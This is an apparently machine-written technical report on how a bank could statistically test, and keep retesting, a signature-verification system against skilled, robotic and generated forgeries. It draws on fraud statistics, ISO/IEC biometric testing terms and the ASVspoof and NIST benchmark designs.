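Bird tested only 25 forgeries per robot in *Robotic and Generative Adversarial Attacks in Offline Writer-independent Signature Verification*. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the acceptance rate is with so few trials. For eight acceptances out of 25, the lower end of the interval is the true rate at which eight or more acceptances would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which eight or fewer would.

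| Attack | Before retraining | 95% interval | After retraining | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iDraw plotter | 8 of 25 | 15–54% | 2 of 25 | 1–26% |
| Line-us arm | 6 of 25 | 9–45% | 3 of 25 | 3–31% |
| GAN, large set | 297 of 1,000 | 27–33% | 50 of 1,000 | 4–7% |

The plotter's two intervals overlap, and a true rate of 20% both before and after retraining is compatible with each result. But the overlap doesn't prove that retraining had no effect. If it had none and the two sets of forgeries were independent, a difference this large would occur about 7% of the time.

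Bird seems to have retested the same 25 drawings, so it also matters which ones changed, but the study gives only the totals. If the two that passed after retraining were among the original eight, six drawings went from accepted to rejected and none went the other way. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If both were new, eight drawings went from accepted to rejected and two went the other way, which would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Retraining probably helped against the plotter, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

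Bird considers the defence acceptable because the acceptance rates fell below the verifier's overall error rate of about 13%, which Bird calls the study's margin of error. But that error rate doesn't measure the uncertainty in a count of two acceptances out of 25, whose confidence interval extends to 26%.

The FAR is also uncertain when the verifier accepts no forgeries. If the true FAR is p, the chance of no acceptances in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the "rule of three". If the verifier rejects all 25 forgeries, the FAR could still be about 12%. The bank would need 300 forgeries, all rejected, to claim a FAR below 1%, and the claim would apply only to that kind of forgery.

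These calculations treat every forgery as an independent trial, but the bank's 200 volunteer forgeries cover only 20 customers. Ten forgeries of one signature tend to succeed or fail together. A common correction divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of forgeries per customer and ρ measures how similar the results for one customer are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the 200 forgeries are worth only about 71 independent ones. The interval around the 5% result then widens from 2–9% to about 1–13%. Adding customers would narrow it more than adding the same number of forgeries of the customers already in the test.

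### Success against effort

The 20% for practised forgers means little unless the bank says how much they practised. It could have the forgers make 80 new forgeries at each of several stages and plot the results:

| Practice per forger | Accepted | FAR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 80 | 5% |
| 5 hours | 9 of 80 | 11% |
| 10 hours | 13 of 80 | 16% |
| 20 hours | 15 of 80 | 19% |
| 40 hours | 16 of 80 | 20% |

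Most of the improvement came in the first ten hours, and the curve seems to level off. But the 95% interval for 16 of 80 runs from 12% to 30%, so the bank can report about 20% after 40 hours but can't rule out that more practice would help. The bank should also say why it stopped at 40 hours, for instance because the threat model allowed no more or because the money ran out.

The 20.6% equal error rate for trained forgers in the 2006 handwriting experiment likewise reflects only one level of effort. Ballard and colleagues say that a dedicated forger would probably spend much more than the two hours their forgers had.

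Effort also includes money, queries and samples of the target's signature. The bank should vary one of these at a time, since a forger with 40 hours and one old cheque may do worse than a forger with ten hours and a video of the customer signing. Ballard and colleagues describe a small trial by Zoebisch and Vielhauer in which four people forged signatures. Showing them an image of the signature increased false acceptances, and replaying the pen's movement doubled them again. However, the trial didn't report how many genuine signatures the verifier rejected, so the verifier may have been lenient.

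ISO/IEC describes an approach that needs fewer tests, in which testers try only the best fakes they can make and then rate the effort and expertise those fakes required. This doesn't show how well a less determined attacker would do.

### Customers whose signatures are easy to forge

Suppose the verifier accepts 40% of skilled forgeries of one-tenth of customers' signatures and 1.1% for everybody else. The average FAR is

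0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1.1% ≈ 5%,

the same as the bank's result for volunteers. An attacker who can recognise the weak signatures succeeds 40% of the time. Even one who picks correctly only half the time succeeds about 21% of the time.

Biometrics researchers call people who are easy to imitate "lambs". The name comes from Doddington and colleagues' classification of speakers, which also includes "goats", who are hard for a system to recognise, and "wolves", who are good at imitating others. In *On Hunting Animals of the Biometric Menagerie for Online Signature*, Houmani and Garcia-Salicetti (2016) looked for these groups among 100 people in the MCYT dataset, which had 25 skilled forgeries of each person's signature, made by five forgers.

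People were first grouped by their scores from two online verifiers, one using dynamic time warping and the other comparing 40 overall features. The second verifier produced significantly more lambs (people who are easy to impersonate), so whether a person counted as a lamb depended partly on the verifier.

They then measured the signatures directly. Let p(z) be the probability density of a person's genuine signatures at pen position z, and q(z) that of the forgeries. For each genuine signature and each forgery, they calculated

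D = ½ [Σ p log₂(p/q) + Σ q log₂(q/p)],

where the sums run over all the points in that signature or forgery. They averaged the results for each person. A low D means that the forgeries closely match the genuine signatures. The group with the lowest D had a higher FAR on both verifiers at most thresholds, especially compared with the group with the highest D. Their signatures were also simpler.

This is good evidence that the risk differs between people, but it doesn't show that an attacker could find the lambs. Calculating D requires forgeries of each person's signature, so a person may have had a low D because their five forgers happened to be good. However, attackers can judge simplicity by eye, and Houmani and Garcia-Salicetti cite earlier work on offline signatures in which verifiers did best on complex, legible ones. But in the 2006 experiment, adjusting for the larger share of easy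 targets changed the trained forgers' equal error rate by less than one percentage point.

If the bank looks for lambs, it should identify them with half of the forgeries and measure their FAR with the other half. Suppose every customer's true FAR were 5%. Among 20 customers with ten forgeries each, one or two would have at least two forgeries accepted by luck, and would look like lambs with a FAR of 20% or more. The bank could also let its forgers choose their victims from a set of old cheques, to test whether forgers can recognise easy signatures.

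### What a stricter threshold costs customers

The bank could respond to its practised forgers by raising the threshold. With 10,000 genuine cheques a day, the effects might be:

| Threshold | Genuine cheques refused per day | Volunteers' forgeries accepted | Practised forgers' forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 200 (2%) | 10% | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| 70 | 500 (5%) | 5% | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| 80 | 1,200 (12%) | 2% | 9 of 80 (11%) |
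| 90 | 2,500 (25%) | 0.5% | 4 of 80 (5%) |

To reduce the practised forgers' success rate to 5%, the bank would have to refuse 2,500 genuine cheques a day instead of 500. On average, a customer who writes 60 cheques a year would have 15 refused instead of three.

Some customers would suffer far more than others. In the study of MCYT signers, 5% had signatures that were both hard to recognise and easy to forge. A higher threshold would often reject their genuine signatures and might still accept a good forgery. The bank might do better to ask these customers to confirm their cheques another way.

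### The standard terms

Two ISO/IEC standards define the usual terms for reporting such results. ISO/IEC 19795-1, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), covers ordinary performance. It defines the FAR and FRR as shares of transactions. Detection error trade-off (DET) is its term for the relationship between the two kinds of error at different thresholds. The bank's threshold table is a DET table that covers two kinds of forgery.

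The standard distinguishes three types of evaluation. A technology evaluation runs algorithms on stored samples, as SVC 2021 did. A scenario evaluation tests a complete system with volunteers in a simulated application, such as depositing photographed cheques. An operational evaluation uses the real application and its users. ISO/IEC is revising the 2021 edition and has a draft.

ISO/IEC 19795-1 excludes people who deliberately try to defeat the system. Signature researchers still use "FAR" for skilled forgeries, but the terms designed for attacks are in ISO/IEC 30107-3 (2023). It calls fakes made by one method a "species" and requires testers to rate each species separately. For the bank, tracings and plotter drawings would be separate species.

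| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Share of one species of attack that a detector mistakes for genuine use |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Share of genuine uses that a detector mistakes for attacks |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Share of one species of attack that the whole verification system accepts |
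| IAPAR at a given attack potential | IAPAR of the most successful species available to attackers with a given level of knowledge, skill, resources and motivation |
| Concealer attack presentation reject rate (CAPRR) | Share of one species of attack that succeeds in getting the attacker's own identity rejected |
| Relative IAPAR (RIAPAR) | IAPAR plus FRR at one threshold |

APCER and BPCER measure the errors of a separate attack detector, which the bank's verifier doesn't have. The 20% for practised forgers is an IAPAR, and CAPRR applies to the customer who disguises a signature. The 25% for injected files has no equivalent in the standard, which covers only attacks at the sensor.

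RIAPAR penalises a system that stops forgers by refusing genuine customers. Against practised forgers, the bank's RIAPAR is 25% at threshold 70, 23% at 80 and 30% at 90. The threshold with the lowest RIAPAR isn't necessarily the best for the bank, because RIAPAR gives wrong refusals and accepted forgeries equal weight. The bank sees thousands of genuine cheques for every forged one, and loses far more on an accepted forgery than on a wrong refusal.

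ISO/IEC also warns that an error rate above zero proves only that a kind of attack can work. Another tester or laboratory might get a higher or lower rate.

### From success rate to expected loss

A FAR is the chance of success once somebody attacks. To estimate losses, the bank also needs to know how often each attack happens, how much a successful one costs and how many successes later checks stop. If N is the number of attacks a year, p the FAR, d the share of accepted forgeries that later checks stop and S the loss from each of the rest, the expected annual loss is

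N × p × (1 − d) × S.

Published fraud figures help with some of these. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banking industry's trade body, divides cheque fraud in 2025 into three types:

| Type | Cases | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen cheque with a forged signature | 364 | £1.7m |
| Genuine cheque with an altered amount or payee | 292 | £1.9m |
| Counterfeit cheque | 139 | £0.5m |

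Forged signatures cost about £4,700 per case. Altered cheques cost more in total, and even a perfect signature verifier would accept them, because the customer's signature is genuine. Total cheque fraud losses of £4.1 million were the lowest the organisation has reported. Banks prevented another £107.4 million, or 96% of all attempted cheque fraud by value.

The Banque de France's *Rapport 2025 de l'OSMP* (2026) puts cheque fraud in France at €69 per €100,000 paid. Stolen cheques made up 90% of fraudulent cheques, and detection at deposit stopped 41% of the fraud. The gap between 96% and 41% may reflect different ways of counting, so a bank shouldn't adopt either figure as its own d.

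None of these figures give a FAR. The British cases are frauds that caused losses, and the report doesn't record how many forged signatures banks refused or whether software checked them. The American figures are even harder to use. *What 2025 SAR Data Reveals About Fraud Across Payment Systems* (Witchey, 2026) counts 475,878 suspicious activity reports about cheques in 2025, but these are suspicions rather than confirmed frauds. The article also gives identical totals for cards and for one type of bank transfer, so at least one of those totals is probably wrong.

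The bank would have to estimate the remaining numbers from its own records. Suppose that later checks stop half of all accepted forgeries:

| Attacker | Attacks a year | FAR | Loss per success | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chequebook thief | 300 | 2% | $500 | $1,500 |
| Practised forger | 50 | 20% | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| Technical outsider | 4 | 25% | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Insider | 0.1 | 80% | $300,000 | $12,000 |

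The insider succeeds four times as often as the practised forger, but the expected losses are similar because insider attacks are so rare. The expected loss also doesn't show that the bank would lose nothing to insiders in most years and $300,000 in a bad one.

The 95% interval of 12% to 30% for practised forgers gives an expected loss between $7,500 and about $19,000. But if the bank's guess of 50 attacks a year were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the expected loss could be from $1,250 to $125,000. Investigating past fraud might therefore improve the estimate more than collecting another hundred forgeries.

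The bank can use the same numbers to choose the threshold. Raising it from 70 to 80 would add 700 wrong refusals a day, which would cost $3,500 in clerks' time at $5 each. It would save about $109 per attack by a practised forger, so it would pay for itself only if there were at least 32 such attacks a day. With 50 a year, the bank would do better to keep the threshold at 70 and have a clerk check large cheques.

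The break-even figure is useful because the number of attacks can change quickly. In Britain, UK Finance recorded 45% more forged-signature cases in 2025 than in 2024, even though total cheque fraud cases fell by 28%.

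## Repeating the test as attacks change

The 20% acceptance rate for the bank's practised forgers applies to one version of the verifier and one group of forgers. It may stop being accurate when the supplier updates the model or forgers get better tools. There are four main ways to keep a test up to date.

| Design | What changes over time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open leaderboard with fixed data | The verifiers | Developers can tune their verifiers to the forgeries |
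| Benchmark with new attacks each round | The verifiers and the attacks | Years can pass between rounds |
| Standing team of attackers | The attacks, in response to each verifier | The verifier may only get better at stopping that team |
| Monitoring of real fraud | Whatever criminals do | The bank learns of an attack only after it happens, if at all |

### A leaderboard with forgeries from 2021

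SVC-onGoing, the competition for online signatures, accepts new verifiers at any time, but its organisers don't seem to have updated the forgeries since 2021. In August 2026, its website still listed the same two datasets and no new forgeries.

Tolosana and colleagues set no limit on the number of submissions, and the website displays each error rate immediately. A team could therefore make small changes to its verifier and keep those that lower the error, much as a hill-climbing attacker uses scores. The teams run their own verifiers and upload only the scores, so the organisers couldn't test old entries on new forgeries without the teams' help.

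Earlier competitions collected new signatures each time. The best equal error rate (EER) was 2.84% in 2004, 2.2% in 2009 and 3.33% in 2021. The signers, devices and forgeries all changed between competitions, so these figures don't show a trend, and verifiers probably didn't get worse despite the higher rate in 2021.

### How ASVspoof renews its attacks

Researchers on voice verification have renewed their attacks several times. ASVspoof is a series of challenges for programs that detect fake speech.

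| Round | Main attacks added |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Ten programs that synthesise speech or convert one voice into another |
| 2017 | Replayed recordings |
| 2019 | Neural speech synthesis and voice conversion; replay under controlled, simulated conditions |
| 2021 | A separate task for deepfake speech |
| 2024 | Attacks tuned against detectors; adversarial examples |

The first round already withheld five of the ten attack programs from training and added them in the test, according to *Anti-spoofing Methods for Automatic SpeakerVerification System* (2017). Participation grew, and *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) reports entries from 63 teams.

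Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe how the latest round made its attacks respond to detectors. The organisers divided a public collection of speech recordings into three parts:

1. One group of contributors used part A to build speech synthesisers. The organisers trained substitute detectors on the results.
2. Another group used part B to build new attacks, tried them on the substitutes and tuned them.
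3. That group then used the tuned attacks to imitate the speakers in part C. Some of the fakes also went through filters designed to fool a detector or a voice verifier.

The training data contained eight attacks, the development data eight others and the test data 16 more. Teams could make up to four trial submissions a day on part of the test data, but only one final submission on all of it.

| Detector | EER |
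|---|---|
| RawNet2, an older design | 36.04% |
| AASIST, an older design | 29.12% |
| Best entry using only the challenge's training data | 8.61% |
| Best entry using outside data as well | 2.59% |

Both older designs had done well in previous rounds, but the organisers retrained them on the new data, so the results don't show how a detector already in use would have performed. Wang and colleagues suggest that lower-quality recordings, as well as stronger attacks, contributed to the high error rates. The substitute detectors also included AASIST and RawNet2, so contributors had tuned their attacks against these two designs, which may explain some of the gap between the old designs and the new entries.

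Even updated attacks become outdated. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) still calls the 2024 round the most recent one, and its test attacks are no longer secret because researchers now have the correct answers. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports an EER of 0.14% on it. If this developer's claim about its own product is right, the round can hardly distinguish the best detectors any more. Other recent detectors still have trouble with particular attacks. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an overall EER of 3.60%, with results for single attacks between 0.48% and 7.74%.

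An old attack can also stay dangerous, so a tester who drops one because of its age may miss a weakness. MaryTTS, an open-source speech synthesiser, was one of the five withheld programs in 2015, and the organisers used it again in 2024. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) lists it among the attacks that most affected a new system, alongside several adversarial ones.

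### NIST's unnamed attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests programs that detect masks, photographs and other presentation attacks on face recognition. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack attempts of nine types. Developers sent NIST their software, and NIST ran it on images that never left its own computers. NIST can therefore rerun the same software on new attacks.

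NIST used nine publicly documented attack types but didn't tell developers which ones, to discourage them from tuning to particular attacks. Afterwards it named only the types that several developers detected well, and published the error rates for the others under labels such as "PA Type 4". When the algorithms wrongly flagged 1% of genuine images, the best one for detecting people impersonating someone else missed 13% of these attacks, and the best one for detecting people hiding their own identity missed 62%.

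In a NIST test, a small change to a known attack raised every algorithm's error rate, in some cases by a lot. People held a photograph or a tablet up to the camera to impersonate someone else, and four algorithms caught every attempt while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine images. When NIST zoomed in so that the edges of the photograph and the person's hands were out of view, the best algorithm missed 0.5% of attempts.

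### Standing attackers and fraud records

A standing team can respond faster than a public challenge. If the bank adds a defence in March, the team can attack it in April. No published study of signatures seems to have used such a team to test several versions of a verifier, so there is no evidence on how much it would find.

Fraud records are the only one of the four sources that can reveal an attack no tester thought of. NIST lists suspected and confirmed fraud rates among its measures for identity systems. But confirmed frauds are rare. Suppose the bank finds an average of five forged cheques a year that its verifier accepted, and investigates if it finds ten or more. If cases occur independently, there is a 3% chance of a false alarm in an ordinary year. If forgers became twice as successful, the bank would expect ten cases, but it would still have a 46% chance of finding fewer and not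 investigating.

A rise in cases also doesn't show whether forgers have improved or there are just more of them. The bank could rerun its stored forgeries to check that the verifier hasn't got worse, then try to reproduce the methods in the new cases.

### Which features suit signatures

Testers of signature verification could withhold attacks, report results separately for each attack and run the tests on their own computers. The 2024 ASVspoof procedure would also work for signatures, with outside contributors tuning computer-generated forgeries against substitute verifiers and then using the same programs to imitate a new group of volunteers. NIST's zoomed photographs suggest that testers could renew old paper forgeries inexpensively by photographing them again with different phones, lighting and cropping.

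The scale of ASVspoof would be much harder to match. Its organisers used existing recordings of over 4,000 speakers and produced about 540,000 fake recordings for one part of the test. People publish recordings of their voices but have good reasons not to publish their signatures. Programs can also generate fake speech for new speakers, whereas people need time to make skilled handwritten forgeries, and each round requires recruiting and training new forgers.

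NIST's detectors look for signs of an artificial object, such as the edge of a mask. A human forger uses only an ordinary pen, so a signature test has to measure whether the verifier accepts the forgery as the target's signature. Looking for artificial traces makes more sense for printed and machine-drawn signatures.

### A testing cycle for the bank

The bank could combine the four designs. It would keep a library of forgeries and give each batch a version number. For each batch, it would record the date, the attacker's profile, tools and practice, how the forgeries reached the verifier, and which version of the verifier the attacker had practised against.

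An altered image exploits one particular model, so the bank also has to store the program that made it and run that program on each new model. The bank can reuse handwritten forgeries because they don't depend on the model, unless the forger had feedback from it.

The supplier should see some of the library so that it can fix weaknesses, but not all of it. Suppose the bank gives the supplier forgeries from two generators and withholds those from a third. After an update, the false acceptance rate falls from 25% to 5% for the two known generators but only from 25% to 22% for the withheld one. The supplier has probably trained the verifier to recognise quirks of the two known generators. The bank could then release the withheld forgeries so that the supplier can work on that weakness, and withhold new ones in their place.

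Certain events should trigger a retest:

| Trigger | What to test |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the verifier | All stored forgeries, and altered images computed for the new model |
| A better signature generator appears | New imitations of the same volunteers' signatures, as files and on paper |
| The bank discovers a fraud | A reconstruction of the method, with variations |
| The bank changes the threshold or attempt limit | Series of attempts by human forgers under the new rules |
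| A year passes without a full test | New forgeries by new people |

Old forgeries serve as regression tests, which check that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness. The bank should compare the results for each forgery as well as the totals. An update might reduce accepted forgeries from 16 of 80 to 14 by rejecting seven that used to pass and accepting five that the old version rejected. The total would be slightly better, but the bank should find out what those five have in common.

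### Comparing results when the attacks have changed

Suppose the bank tested its verifier in 2026, then tested an updated verifier in 2027 with new forgeries. It accepted 20% in the first test and 22% in the second, so the update seems to have achieved nothing. To find out, the bank runs the old verifier on the new forgeries and the new verifier on the old ones:

| Verifier | 2026 forgeries accepted | 2027 forgeries accepted |
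|---|---|---|
| 2026 version | 40 of 200 (20%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| 2027 version | 16 of 200 (8%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |

The new forgeries are more dangerous, since they raised the old verifier's FAR by 15 percentage points. The update lowered the FAR on those forgeries by 13 points. Together these account for the overall rise:

22 − 20 = (35 − 20) + (22 − 35) = 15 − 13 = 2.

If the new verifier had instead accepted 68 of the 2027 forgeries (34%), the update would have helped a great deal against old forgeries but hardly at all against new ones. The bank would expect this result if the supplier had tuned the verifier to the 2026 set.

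The comparison is fair only if both versions reject the same share of genuine signatures. The bank can't just keep the threshold at 70, because a score of 70 may mean something different after an update. In the 2024 ASVspoof round, the organisers also tested entries at a threshold fixed in advance, and the best entry that used outside data accepted every fake because its scores were on a different scale. The bank should run both versions on the same genuine signatures and set each version's threshold to reject 5% of them.

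How the forgers practiced can also bias the comparison. If the 2027 forgers got feedback from the 2026 verifier, their forgeries may exploit its particular weaknesses, and the 35% would make the update look better than it is. The same bias may have put AASIST and RawNet2 at a disadvantage in the ASVspoof results. The bank could include forgeries by people who had no feedback from either version.

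All of this requires a working copy of the old verifier, so the bank's contract should let it keep one for testing. If the supplier refuses, the bank can instead use the fixed second verifier with which it judges the quality of forgeries, though the supplier's verifier may respond differently to the new forgeries.

### Costs and objections

Repeated testing with people is expensive. Eight forgers who each practise for 40 hours at $25 an hour would cost $8,000 a round, not counting staff time. The bank's estimated loss to practised forgers is only $12,500 a year, so even if each round led to changes that halved the loss, it would cost more than it saved. This is a good reason not to run a full test after every update, but most of the work doesn't need repeating. Rerunning stored forgeries costs very little, and the bank can collect new human forgeries only for the annual test. The supplier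 could also run one test for all its customers. Split among 20 banks, the forgers' pay would be $400 per bank.

A verifier can also learn to detect one team's forgeries without getting better at detecting other people's. SigNet seems to have learned the habits of the GPDS forgers, and a supplier that trains on the same eight people's work every year would risk the same result. The bank can replace some of the team each year and always withhold certain forgers' work from the supplier. If the verifier does much better against the forgers whose work the supplier has seen, the bank should rely on the results for the withheld forgers. ASVspoof reduces this problem by taking attacks from many laboratories.

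Publishing the attacks could help criminals. NIST therefore published error rates without naming the attacks that most algorithms missed, which warns buyers without telling attackers what to try. But other researchers can't easily check a result if they don't know the attack. The bank could share the details with other testers under a confidentiality agreement and publish them once suppliers have fixed the weakness. Secrecy achieves less when the attack only uses a public handwriting generator, because criminals can already download it.

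Privacy is harder to reconcile with regression testing, because the bank should delete volunteers' signatures once it no longer needs them, but regression testing requires keeping them for years. Keeping only the extracted features isn't enough, because a new verifier may extract different ones from the original image. The bank could ask volunteers to agree to a fixed period, such as five years, and replace a fifth of the volunteers each year. If someone withdraws, the bank should delete that person's signatures and all forgeries of them, then recalculate the old results without them so that later comparisons remain fair.

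### Standards and legal requirements

NIST's face test left out injection attacks, and standards for testing them are recent. The European standards body CEN published *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) as a provisional specification for systems that check people's identities remotely. It is valid for three years at first, and after two years CEN asks its members whether to turn it into a full standard. *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, notes that the specification applies to other biometrics as well as faces.

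ISO and its partner IEC are developing an international version that starts from the European text, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. It was still a working draft in June 2026. ISO's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* will include guidance on writing a test plan. The bank could use these documents to plan its tests of modified apps, even though depositing a cheque isn't the kind of identity check they describe. They are less relevant to attacks by insiders. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025), a set of slides by the editor of both documents, lists overriding the comparison and changing the score as separate points of attack.

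American federal guidelines have stricter requirements but apply to few signature verifiers. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) cover people who log in to government information systems over a network. They don't cover a private bank that checks signatures on cheques, but they would be relevant to a government service that let people log in by signing on a screen. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against these guidelines, has added criteria for detecting injection attacks.

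A draft of the guidelines lowered the maximum false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. This rate normally corresponds to the FAR for random forgeries. The bank's verifier accepted 1 in 1,000 of these at threshold 70, which is ten times the draft's limit. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 30,000 independent random forgeries, all rejected, to show that a verifier met the new limit. This test would not measure how often the verifier accepts skilled forgeries.

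The EU AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" systems to be suitably accurate and secure, including against adversarial examples. Its list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, which appears to exclude the bank's verifier. A similar program could still be high-risk if used differently. For example, the Act also treats systems that help police judge the reliability of evidence as high-risk, which might include a program that checks a disputed signature in a criminal investigation.

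So neither the NIST guidelines nor the AI Act's high-risk rules seem to require the bank to test its cheque verifier against new forgeries. Banking and data-protection rules may still impose other duties, and the bank could write retests into its contract with the supplier.
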